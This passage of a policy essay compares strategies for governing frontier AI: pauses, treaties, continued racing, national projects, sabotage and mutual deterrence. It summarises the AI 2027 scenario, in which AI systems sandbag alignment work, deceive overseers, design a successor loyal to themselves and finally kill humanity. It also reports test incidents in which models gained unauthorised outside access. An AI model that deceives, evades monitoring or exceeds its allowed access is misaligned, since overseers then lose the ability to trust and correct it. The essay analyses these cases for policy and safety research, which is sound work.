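Two options can also delay American AI progress by the same amount and have little else in common. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months, but that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much Chinese progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). Suppose the United States either stopped all frontier progress for a year or made a deal under which both countries worked at half speed for two years. Two years at half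 speed produce one year's progress, so either way the American frontier would end up a year behind where it would have been.

The domestic pause uses up the American lead, while the joint slowdown leaves the gap in capability about what it was at the start, and the deal can continue. The AI Futures Project thinks that domestic measures can gain at most a year or so of time, and international ones years or even decades. But Washington could impose a domestic pause on its own with little preparation, whereas a deal needs at least one other government to agree to everything, including who the auditors are.

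What gets restricted matters just as much. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year, algorithms become twice as efficient every year, and capability depends on the product of the two. After three years without limits, developers have 8 × 8 = 64 times as much effective computing power as they began with. If governments ban only one of these, new chips or new algorithms, the other continues to double every year and the figure is 8. Developers would have reached 8 in a year and a half without a ban, so after three years either ban has delayed them by a year and a half.

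When a ban on new chips ends, anyone who wants to race has excellent algorithms but still has to manufacture the hardware. If the ban was on new algorithms instead, eight times as many chips are already running and only the research is missing, which AI systems might by then be able to do very quickly. Tom Davidson calls such spare compute "dry tinder" and criticises *AI 2040*'s Plan A for accumulating it. Larsen (2026), one of the scenario's authors, takes the objection seriously in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* and proposes a version of the plan that mainly limits compute instead of algorithms, adding that this would be easier to enforce. Larsen also suggests working out "GPU arms control", in which countries agree to limit how many AI chips they own or acquire.

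Limits on chips become less effective over time because algorithms keep improving and spreading. A covert project with a small hidden stock of chips therefore gets more out of them every year.

### Five dimensions

A map that avoids these mistakes must record at least five things about each option: how much time it gains, who enforces it, what it restricts, who takes part, and what ends it.

The time a treaty would gain depends on how much a cut in compute would slow AI progress, which nobody can yet estimate with much precision. Larsen gives the AI Futures Project's best guess that an intelligence explosion would go six times slower with a tenth of the compute, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8. Across that interval, an explosion that would have taken one year would take three and a half to eight years. The same treaty could therefore provide ample time or barely enough.

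The timing of a delay also matters. The AI Futures Project argues that limiting companies to spending a fixed share of their compute on research would cause most of the delay while AI is still relatively weak. It would prefer the delay to come late in the intelligence explosion, when the danger is greatest and more capable AI could help with alignment. A map of the options should therefore show the stage at which each delay comes as well as its length in months.

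Enforcement and participation are easy to confuse. A domestic law binds companies that might prefer not to be regulated. Sabotage restrains a country that has agreed to nothing, and a voluntary pause has participants but no enforcer. The dimensions are not independent, because participation also roughly limits how much time an option can gain. A company acting alone can delay only until a rival overtakes it, a country acting alone can gain perhaps a year, and only a wider agreement can gain decades.

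A restriction could target the supply of chips, the share of compute that goes to research, the measured capability of models, or the use of AI to do AI research. The AI Futures Project lists these and several other targets. It also sorts proposals by how the rule works, whose authority it rests on, who audits it, and how much the auditor can see. The last two matter a great deal for verification. The scheme has no category for what ends a restriction, perhaps because the project drew it up mainly with American regulation in mind, which it expects to be fairly short-lived.

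The central question about a halt is what would end it. Larsen notes that variants of Plan S have different conditions for restarting: progress in alignment, working lie detectors, human uploads (copies of people's minds running on computers), or ways to make people more intelligent. These halts could begin with the same signatories, inspectors and banned activities, but one might last a few years and another several generations. Barnett and Scher would wait for justified confidence that AI progress could resume without catastrophe, which leaves open who decides that the confidence is justified. A prohibition needs no exit condition and by default lasts until lawmakers repeal it.

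### Three hard cases

Some proposals shift along the range from racing to prohibition depending on what others do. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends one such proposal against Alexander. A leading AI company would announce that it has stopped capability research, or at least all its frontier training runs. It would define the pause in its own terms, which is simpler than negotiating a common definition, and move the affected staff to alignment and product work. If others didn't pause in response, the company would resume training.

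A company that pauses alone restricts its own training, enforces the rule on itself, and can resume if rivals don't follow. The pause could waste a few months or, if every company joins, gain much more time, and nobody can tell which at the start. Anthropic's stated condition for a pause requires rivals to act first, and if every company took that position, none would start. Irving's version avoids this problem, but Irving admits that conditional pauses rely on ambiguous evidence, of a kind that companies tend not to act on.

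People disagree about whether burning the lead is a form of racing. In Alexander's account, the leading companies that care about alignment pause together for as long as their joint lead lasts, which might be two months or six. They use the time to do alignment research with AI on the brink of superintelligence, then release a superintelligence just before the less careful companies overtake them. Alexander calls this dangerous, but finds it hard to think of anything better for a world that can't get a global pause. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replies that the plan is functionally the same as openly racing to dominate, because in both, people who consider themselves the good guys accelerate to reach powerful AI first.

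Buterin seems to be right until the pause begins. Nothing is restricted before then, and the plan even rewards going faster, because a longer lead allows a longer pause. After that, the two courses differ. Capability progress stops for some months, and the pause ends when a rival gets close. But the only enforcers are the companies themselves, when they have the most to gain by continuing. If the AI Futures Project is right that the winner of a race won't slow down alone, and the joint pause fails in the same way, this option becomes *AI 2040*'s Plan D. An outside observer couldn't tell this option from Plan D until very late, which is a serious defect in a plan that requires the public's trust.

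The third case is an international project to build frontier AI, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory. Larsen lists it among the plans that might compete with Plan A. Governments would develop the most advanced systems together and keep every other project substantially behind. Everyone outside the project would face something close to a prohibition, enforced by states, while the project's only limits would be those its members chose.

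Its structure resembles that of Barnett and Scher's US National Project, in which one country builds the most advanced AI and controls what others may do. The main difference is who takes part, which matters enormously for the risks of war and dictatorship. For the risk of misaligned takeover, it matters less than how fast the project goes. Larsen's one-sentence description doesn't specify the pace, and members might want to hurry if they feared a partner was about to leave. A single project removes the competition that makes companies rush, but its members would still have to choose to go slowly.

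## Continued racing with light regulation

Continued racing is the option that requires nobody to change course. Companies develop AI at close to full speed, devote a small share of their staff and compute to safety, and face mainly transparency rules. California's SB 53, for example, makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but does not restrict what they build. *AI 2040* calls this option Plan D.

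Light-Touch is the scenario in Barnett and Scher's map closest to continued racing with light regulation. In it, private companies keep developing AI and the government intervenes little. They say it would bring economic benefits quickly and be easy to implement, since it is the default, but they rate its risks of misuse and loss of control as high. They also call it untenable because they expect governments to step in once AI matters enough to their militaries and economies.

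A race can continue despite light regulation, though. In *AI 2027*, officials join the committee that oversees the leading company, and in one of the two endings they help vote to keep racing.

### A story with two endings

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose Chinese rival is DeepCent. OpenBrain's competitors start out three to nine months behind. The scenario assumes that AI can speed up AI research, and that China stays close enough for the US government to see any delay as dangerous. It also assumes that developers can't set an AI's goals directly and can only reward behaviour that looks right, and that they can't tell whether an AI is honest or only appears to be unless its answers are easy to check. OpenBrain also puts little effort into alignment. Of the 200 staff who know what its best model can do in early 2027, 140 work on capabilities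 and ten on alignment.

The table shows how fast things then move. The last column compares the pace of algorithmic progress with what people would manage without AI.

| Date in the story | System | Ability | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Nearly matches top experts at designing and running experiments | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Codes better than any human | 4 times |
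| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Does AI research better than any human | About 50 times |
| November 2027 | Agent-5 | Far exceeds the best human AI researchers | Not given |
| Mid-2028 | Agent-5, after redesigning itself | Far exceeds top humans in every field | Not given |

In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, estimates that going from automated coding to superintelligence would take about a year. Plan D has later dates but apparently a similar pace. The AI Futures Project has superintelligence arriving in 2030 if governments don't act, and Larsen, quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026), contrasts a decade of careful development with the "single year" that the status quo would allow. Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated AI research, the end of 2028, would make the gap before superintelligence slightly longer than a year.

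The story branches over Agent-4. Agent-3, which monitors it, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks, almost as if the model had been trying to do them badly. Probes of its internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and takeover when its work doesn't call for them. The alignment researchers circulate a memo, a whistleblower leaks it to the *New York Times*, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders.

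In October 2027 the committee has to decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4 internally. The worried researchers want to stop. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind, partly because Chinese spies stole Agent-2 in February. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in one version of the scenario and 6–4 against it in the other.

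In the race ending, the committee votes to continue. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 makes sure the committee sees only reassuring evidence. China, now three months behind and frightened, offers large concessions in return for a pause. The president declines because America is winning. Both countries then let their AIs direct a huge build-up of robots and weapons.

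In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs propose a peace deal under which a successor they design together will replace them both. The two governments believe the successor will look after their peoples, but it serves the AIs that designed it. In mid-2030 the successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain cuts the shared memory through which Agent-4's copies coordinate and brings in dozens of outside researchers. They question the copies separately and catch them telling contradictory lies. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which has to reason in English that people can read. The switch slows OpenBrain down, because Safer-1 makes research 20 times faster, while Agent-4 had made it 70 times faster. By December DeepCent has caught up. OpenBrain pulls ahead again only because the president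 has given it most of the chips of the next five American companies, raising its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%.

The slowdown is short, and superintelligence arrives in April 2028, six months after the vote, while the experts still disagree about whether it is aligned. The president has also rejected a deal with China in favour of trying to win outright. A deal does eventually follow, and Lifland describes it as very similar to the one in the race ending, except that the American AI is now aligned and the Chinese one isn't. Humans keep control, but only a committee of some ten to twenty executives and officials holds it.

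Lifland and his colleagues finished the race ending first, then added a second to show a more hopeful course from roughly the same premises. He told AXRP that they wanted to see what success would require, and worried that a single ending would make them look surer than they were. For a while they tried to write a good ending that didn't depend on solving alignment in two or three months, but they gave up because they couldn't make the geopolitics believable.

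In *AI 2027*, the outcome depends on how hard alignment is as well as on whether the committee votes to race or slow down. The scenario covers only two of the four possible combinations: OpenBrain races and quick fixes fail, or it slows down and a few months are enough. It leaves out the cases where OpenBrain races and the fixes work, or slows down and fails anyway. People who favour racing mostly think the fixes would work, so the race ending illustrates the danger but doesn't refute their view.

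OpenBrain's lead over its American competitors may also be unrealistically large. In a later variant, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two of them are just one month behind, which is about how long OpenBrain needs to replace Agent-4 with something safer.

### "A rival would win"

The usual argument for racing is that someone worse will otherwise build advanced AI first. The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* says that "America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world" and concludes that the government should remove onerous regulation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Developing an AI Action Plan*, a think tank's advice to the government, argues that American dominance grew out of laws that let companies commercialise the early internet, so the US should keep its lead by building faster and avoiding unnecessary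 rules.

AI companies make a related argument about influence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls the company's strategy a "race to the top", in which it raises industry standards by showing how to build AI responsibly. Amodei thinks this works far better if the company is at the frontier. In a long reply to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he lists safety measures that cost Anthropic money, including its support for SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular. Calvin points to the company's decision to drop its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Amodei defends that change as necessary flexibility.

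The objection is that these arguments apply to slowing down unilaterally and have little bearing on rules that bind everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI companies wanted government-backed limits on all of them at once, because none could credibly slow down on its own. Advocates of racing therefore also need to show that no enforceable limit could cover China.

How urgent the race is depends on the size of the American lead, which seems to be much larger in chips than in models. In April 2025, *AI 2027* forecast that China would have about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, with export controls limiting what it could buy and its own chips about three years behind the best. It forecast that China's share would fall to 10% by August 2027, when American companies would have 70%.

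The American lead in models is only four to eight months, if the AI Futures Project is right, and faster American progress also gives Chinese companies more to copy. In the story, the theft of Agent-2 turns a comfortable lead into a close race.

Advocates of racing can use these figures to argue that a single pause could erase a lead of a few months. Opponents can reply that the chip gap will take much longer to close, and that in the slowdown ending this gap allows OpenBrain to lose its lead and win it back. The reply seems right, but winning back the lead also required the forced merger of six companies, which goes well beyond light regulation.

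*Hopes and Fears for President Trump's AI Action Plan*, from the American consumer group Public Knowledge, objects on different grounds, arguing that winning matters only if the American people are the winners. The race ending of *AI 2027* is an extreme example of winning without the public benefiting, since everybody dies even though OpenBrain stays ahead of China throughout.

### "The benefits come sooner"

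Winter and Bullock warn in *Radical Optionality* that strict precaution could delay AI's help with pressing social problems and drive development to countries with less oversight.

A rough calculation shows how strong this argument is. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived, a deal that delayed it from 2030 to 2040 would lose 600 million lives. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so the delay would save as many lives in expectation as it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by 600 million ÷ 8 billion, or 7.5 percentage points. The threshold is lower if future generations count, or if, as is likely, even a superintelligence would take years to cure everything. Someone who puts the whole risk at 2% should still find the argument for speed persuasive. For someone who puts it at 30%, a delay that removed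 even half of the risk would save twice as many lives in expectation as it lost.

Early benefits are also poor evidence of safety. In the race ending, most diseases are curable and poverty has ended before the AI turns against humans.

Some of the benefits don't require a race, because they come from using existing AI more widely. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* suggests that once automated research crosses a danger threshold, governments should encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest work into safety or into spreading the AI they already have. It leaves open whether such pacing would do more good than harm, since governments might implement it badly, a doubt that advocates of racing would share.

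### "We can fix problems as they appear"

Engineers have made most technologies safer by using them and fixing the faults they found. Winter and Bullock cite the libertarian writer Adam Thierer for the view that government should mostly leave AI to the market. His general principle, "permissionless innovation", is that people may experiment by default and society deals with harms if they arise.

Recent experience gives this view mixed support. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems in three security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a batch that staff found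 in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. That batch contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

The company looked for the problem, disclosed it publicly and widened the search, much as Thierer would hope. But a break-in had gone unnoticed for about seven months, even though the company's own files contained the evidence. The company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to guard against chemical and biological misuse, according to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

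It is harder to tell whether a fix has worked when the problem might be dishonesty. OpenBrain's researchers see Agent-3 fabricate less data as its training goes on, but they can't tell from this whether it has become more honest or better at lying.

The best outside check on whether companies can catch such faults is METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk that misaligned models cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models probably couldn't do much in secret, that the misalignment the company knows about would do little harm, and that severe, pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely.

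In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

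This review was fairly light. It relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it, though it removed nothing. The review suggests that in July 2026 safety rested mostly on the limits of what the models could do, though it doesn't show that the models were dangerous. Racing aims to remove those limits as quickly as possible, so its advocates need alignment and monitoring to improve at least as fast, and the review gives them little reason to expect that.

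### "Defence can keep pace"

Some supporters of fast development want to direct it. In 2023, Vitalik Buterin proposed "defensive acceleration", which means investing heavily in technologies that protect people, so that defenders stay ahead of attackers.

Some cases are encouraging. Fortune reported that when OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. Amodei says that Anthropic has blocked potential attempts to use its models for bioweapons. Barnett and Scher are still pessimistic because some technologies, especially biological weapons, look much easier to use for attack than to defend against. They also expect companies to release very capable models openly, and developers can't block misuse of a model that runs on someone else's computer.

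The argument looks better for software than for biology. A software company can send a patch to millions of machines overnight, while a new vaccine takes months to make and longer to distribute. But even good cyberdefence may not help against misalignment, because AIs will increasingly run the defences. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain puts Agent-4 in charge of its network security because nothing else is good enough to keep China out.

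### "AI may be a normal technology"

Much of the case against racing weakens if there is no intelligence explosion, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, but over decades, because people and institutions change slowly even when models improve quickly. They would rather make society resilient than restrict who can build AI.

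Even *AI 2027* contains some support for the sceptics. Agent-3's copies match 50,000 of the best human coders sped up 30 times, yet algorithms improve only four times as fast as normal, because extra coders help less and less and experiments still have to wait for chips. The scenario attributes about half of past AI progress to algorithms and half to growing compute, so the overall pace rises to about ½ × 4 + ½ × 1 = 2.5 times normal. The much larger multipliers come later and require AI that is also far better than people at choosing which experiments to run. A sceptic could accept everything up to Agent-3 but reject that later step, and with it the explosion.

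Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI progress is speeding up. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, and the best task-based tests of automated research can no longer distinguish between the strongest models. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this evidence, since their argument is mainly about how slowly society adopts a technology. But slow adoption by society matters less if the first important user of an AI is the company that built it, and the company uses it to build the next one.

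Winter and Bullock warn that experts often fail to take exponential trends seriously. For over a decade, the International Energy Agency kept predicting that the growth of solar power would level off, while the industry kept growing by about 25% a year. Solar is an awkward example both for people who expect AI progress to level off and for those who expect it to explode, because experts badly underestimated solar's growth, but it remained steady, doubling about every three years.

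The arguments for racing also weaken one another. If AI is a normal technology, a country that falls a few months behind loses some sales, so it can accept rules that slow it down slightly. If a few months could decide who controls the future, that is probably because AI is improving itself very fast, which leaves little time to find and fix its faults. An advocate who relies on both arguments has to believe in something in between, where AI is powerful enough to give the leader a lasting advantage but develops slowly enough for people to keep correcting it. Such a world is possible. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander asks politicians who would gut safety regulation to compete with China, among others, whether they have any vision of where it all ends up. Barnett and Scher haven't yet seen a credible account of how a lightly regulated race could remain stable in the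 long run.

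## National projects, sabotage and deterrence

If governments do step in, as Barnett and Scher expect, they could do more than regulate. A government could merge its leading developers and race for a decisive advantage over everyone else. It could damage a rival's AI programme and use the time gained to work on safety. Or several governments could each threaten to sabotage any bid for dominance, hoping to deter such bids.

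Writers often conflate national projects, sabotage and deterrence, partly because a cyberattack on a data centre could be part of any of them. Deterrence works only if every country's data centres stay vulnerable, which conflicts with a national project's need to protect its own. Deterrence also works best if nobody has to carry out the threat, whereas a sabotage campaign has to do damage to succeed.

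### The national project

In the US National Project scenario, the American government races to build advanced AI and then uses it to control AI development worldwide. Barnett and Scher based the scenario on stories told by Amodei and by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

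The US government might not need to nationalise any company to centralise frontier AI development. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points to the Defense Production Act, under which the president can control the distribution of scarce goods and services and require companies to accept defence contracts. A government that used the act to take most of the advanced chips would in effect ban frontier training runs outside its own project. Lawyers dispute whether the act allows this, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

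The project would then pool the companies' chips and researchers, tighten security, automate AI research and try to gain a lead that rivals could not close. Barnett and Scher list seven challenges it would face.

One difficulty for a national project is keeping the lead, which in models is probably only a few months. Merging rival companies and making them secure would take time. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of the security problems, warns that a project built from existing parts would risk putting Chinese "trojan horses" inside its data centres. It also acknowledges that bringing the supply chains home would take years. By then the lead might be gone. The project would also have to overcome any limits on hardware or algorithms, and a merger would provide only a one-time increase in chips.

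A national project looks strongest as a way to keep advanced AI away from terrorists, because one site is easier to guard than five companies. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their models.

Avoiding war is harder, because the better the project goes, the more reason its rivals have to attack it. Even if they don't attack, the project has to turn better AI into a decisive advantage. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a plan for gaining that advantage without violence, without taking away other countries' sovereignty and without provoking retaliation, but concedes that this may be impossible. An advantage large enough to stop China from ever building superintelligence would probably look to China like a loss of sovereignty.

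The last two challenges are avoiding misaligned AI and a domestic power grab. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that a president couldn't realistically use nuclear weapons to become dictator of the United States, but that superintelligence would be extremely effective in domestic politics too. Centralising AI increases the danger of a power grab by removing competing companies that might have obstructed it.

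These challenges also conflict with one another. Stopping for three months to investigate a suspicious model helps with alignment, but the project may lose its lead. Publishing the project's safety work would reassure Congress but also help China.

If the project succeeds, the United States will control AI development everywhere. Its leaders would have to notice in time if it was going wrong, and abandon it. Hastings-Woodhouse would prepare for this from the start. Congress would authorise a board of technical experts to block new training runs, and a separate team would develop ways to verify a future treaty. Warnings would travel through a channel like CRITIC, the system that carries urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

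The main obstacle, however, may be willingness to act on a warning rather than how quickly it arrives. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the oversight committee votes to keep using Agent-4 despite knowing about the evidence against it. A project whose sole purpose is to win would put its board under the same pressure to continue.

### Sabotage to buy time

A country that can't get far enough ahead could try to hold its rival back. In *AI 2040*'s Plan B, the president declares that no rival may reach superintelligence first, forms a coalition with willing countries, and puts all American AI development into a single project. The United States then attacks Chinese data centres and chip factories, first with cyberattacks and later with physical strikes. The project is supposed to spend the extra time on alignment.

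Plan B therefore includes a national project. But a national project alone depends on the United States developing AI faster than China, whereas Plan B depends on China slowing down so that the United States can slow down too without falling behind.

A cyberattack can be hard to trace and may kill nobody, but the victim repairs the damage and learns from it, so the attacker has to keep finding new ways in. Physical strikes do more lasting damage, but they are unmistakably deliberate acts of war against a nuclear power.

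American data centres are vulnerable as well. *America's Superintelligence Project* claims that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. If attacks are that cheap, China and the United States can both carry them out, and the United States has far more data centres to lose.

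The delay might also be shorter than the damage suggests. Suppose China uses 20% of its AI chips for research and the rest to serve customers, and American attacks destroy 90% of all its chips. If China keeps the same split, its research compute falls tenfold. By Larsen's estimate, an intelligence explosion would then take six years instead of one.

But China could move every surviving chip into research. It would then have 10% of its original stock doing research instead of 20%, so its research compute would only halve. If Larsen's relation also holds for smaller cuts, the slowdown is

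6^(log₁₀ 2) ≈ 1.7

and the explosion takes about 20 months instead of 12. The attacks would have wrecked most of China's AI industry to gain about eight months, and that is before China replaces any chips. Sabotage mostly hurts the customers unless it is thorough enough to leave the research effort short of chips too.

The Plan B scenario has no good ending. By 2031, American analysts believe that China will reach superintelligence within the year. The president can hand control to broadly superhuman AIs whose alignment remains uncertain, or go to war. The AI Futures Project would advise refusing both and switching to a better plan. It thinks Plan B is worse than a deal or a halt even if carried out well, and that a botched attempt would become an ordinary race, with far less trust between the countries than before.

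Some analysts nevertheless want the government to keep sabotage available. Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, wrote *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report calls on the US government to study whether diplomatic, espionage, cyber or kinetic measures could stop China from achieving AGI. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, the report also calls for drills. Studying an option is not the same as recommending it, but Beijing might see little difference if it can see the drills.

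Others want to go on the offensive without slowing down at all. In *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a paper for the America First Policy Institute, Mahmood (2026) accuses China of a coordinated campaign of copying, theft and sabotage, and urges Washington to counter and deter it. Countering China in this way might protect the American lead, but it would make AI safer only if somebody then used the lead to work on safety. Plan B includes that step, but this kind of proposal leaves it out.

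### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage could deter states from aggressive bids for dominance through AI. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state would expect its rivals to sabotage such a project before it succeeded, and so would not attempt one.

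Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, reduces the argument to three claims:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence.
2. If so, China will sabotage American AI projects to prevent it.
3. If both of these hold, the United States will back down instead of risking a third world war.

The same reasoning applies with the countries reversed. Each claim depends on the ones before it, so a government that doubts the first has no reason to act on the others. Leaders who agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI is a normal technology wouldn't start a war over it.

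In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate for an attack that everybody will notice, but under MAIM it has to act beforehand, based on what it believes a rival is about to do. It therefore has to see the rival's progress, interfere in time, and be understood.

Barnett and Scher, who call this scenario Threat of Sabotage, think rivals' AI progress is probably highly visible for now because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips. That could change if algorithms improve enough for smaller sites to do the work. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are serving customers or automating research. Finding that out takes spies or hackers, so deterrence needs security that keeps terrorists out but lets foreign intelligence agencies in. Companies that improve their security for good commercial reasons make this kind of spying harder.

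Deterrence by sabotage assumes that a rival can interfere in time. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain goes from an AI that beats every human researcher to one far beyond them in about two months. A rival would have to detect the advance, confirm it, decide how to respond and act within that time. Destroying a data centre wouldn't destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere, and a country in the middle of an intelligence explosion might be using its newest AI to defend its networks. The assumption looks much more plausible if takeoff lasts several years.

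For deterrence to work, the threatened state has to believe that its rival would attack. It also has to believe that stopping would keep it safe, because a country that expects an attack whatever it does might as well hurry. Covert sabotage makes both harder to believe, since the state may mistake a bug in a training run for an attack, or an attack for a bug. If it mistakes an attack for a bug, it doesn't learn what its rival won't tolerate.

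Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think sabotaging an AI project is relatively easy, since a state can do anything from quietly degrading a training run to bombing the data centre. To reduce misunderstandings, they want the powers to clarify an escalation ladder that runs from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to kinetic strikes. Some critics object that China wouldn't stop at cyberattacks if it faced permanent defeat. But this objection also partly supports deterrence, because a China willing to go further would be harder to ignore as well as more dangerous.

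The boldest claim in "Superintelligence Strategy" is that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the AI powers' position, so governments can only manage it well or badly. Since the paper appeared, American companies have kept racing in public, and OpenAI has announced a target date for an automated AI researcher. If the threat of sabotage exists, it doesn't seem to be slowing anyone down. A supporter could reply that nobody has come close enough to superintelligence to provoke sabotage. That may be true, but it means deterrence will first be tested when a project is close to superintelligence, which is the most dangerous time for it to fail.

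Kokotajlo raised another problem when he compared AI with nuclear weapons. He told Rodriguez and Cox that a country's own warheads are very unlikely to explode on it by accident, whereas its own AIs might well turn on it. Deterrence doesn't address this. It can delay AI development, but the delay is useful only if researchers spend it learning how to align the models.

Deterrence also might not last. Nuclear deterrence has held for decades, but the conditions for MAIM depend on how many chips a dangerous project needs, and that number keeps falling. For this reason, Barnett and Scher treat Threat of Sabotage as a stage countries should move beyond, ideally to an agreement with verification. They suggest looking for credible promises of non-aggression and ways to share AI's benefits, so that countries have a reason to stop besides fear.

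Frelinger and Mueller, writing for RAND, propose a strategy they call "AGI Rideout". The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, so that nobody would gain much by attacking. The strategy does not try to win the race or restrict its pace, and it avoids having to judge how close a rival is to superintelligence. But resilient data centres are harder to sabotage, so a country that adopted Rideout would weaken MAIM. The strategy would also do little if the danger came from the AI itself.

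### More than two states

Other countries also have reason to fear an American or Chinese superintelligence, and some proposals extend deterrence to them. Several middle powers would jointly threaten whichever superpower made a dash for dominance. Some versions combine this with international control of the most advanced AI, so that the threat enforces common rules. (*AI 2040*'s mutually assured compute destruction also uses threats to enforce rules, but only after the United States and China have signed a deal.)

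A larger group would have more sources of intelligence, and a superpower couldn't end the threat through a private bargain with one rival. It is much less clear whether middle powers could slow the United States or China down. Some of them are essential to the chip supply chain, but withholding new chips would not stop the ones already running.

The risk of a mistaken attack also grows with the number of states involved. If each state had a 2% chance per year of attacking on a false alarm, and their errors were independent, the yearly chance of at least one such attack would be about 4% with two states and about 18% with ten.

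### The run that might be the last

Suppose American intelligence learns that a Chinese company has devoted its largest data centre to a single training run and stopped talking to outsiders. The run could produce superintelligence or next year's commercial model.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of runs this large are decisive, and that these warning signs appear in 80% of decisive runs and 10% of ordinary ones. Out of 1,000 runs, 50 are decisive and 40 of those show the signs, but so do 95 of the 950 ordinary runs. The chance that a run that shows the signs is decisive is therefore 40 ÷ 135, or about 30%.

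The government could wait for better intelligence. Suppose that a month's wait is equally likely to raise the suspicion to 60% or to show that the run is harmless. The wait also gives the company time to copy its work elsewhere, so the chance that a strike would stop a decisive run falls from 50% to 20%.

| | Chance of attacking an ordinary run | Chance of stopping a decisive run |
|---|---|---|
| Strike now | 70% | 15% |
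| Wait a month, then strike if suspicion has risen | 20% | 6% |

Striking now raises the chance of stopping superintelligence by nine percentage points and the chance of attacking a nuclear power over an ordinary training run by fifty. It is the better choice only if the benefit of stopping a decisive run is more than about five and a half times the harm of attacking an ordinary one. Someone would accept that trade if they expected permanent subjugation, but not if they expected China to gain a few months of better software.

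This fits what RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports from an exercise about China reaching AGI first. How seriously participants considered responses that might destabilise a crisis depended on what they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain. They also wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether that advantage would last. Stokes similarly says that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out now what intelligence they would need to justify acting.

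Better intelligence would still be incomplete, because the company itself may not know what it is building. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that new capabilities can surprise even a model's developers. A spy with access to every internal message might learn only that the staff hoped the model would be good. If superintelligence comes from thousands of small improvements that AI systems make to one another, there may be no final training run to detect.

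Washington could also ask Beijing to let inspectors in. Beijing could agree, but it might refuse in order to protect ordinary commercial secrets, and the request would alert a guilty company and give it a reason to hurry. The two governments would have to agree on inspections before the crisis, when neither side had anything urgent to hide.

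## Slowing down without a treaty: companies and domestic law

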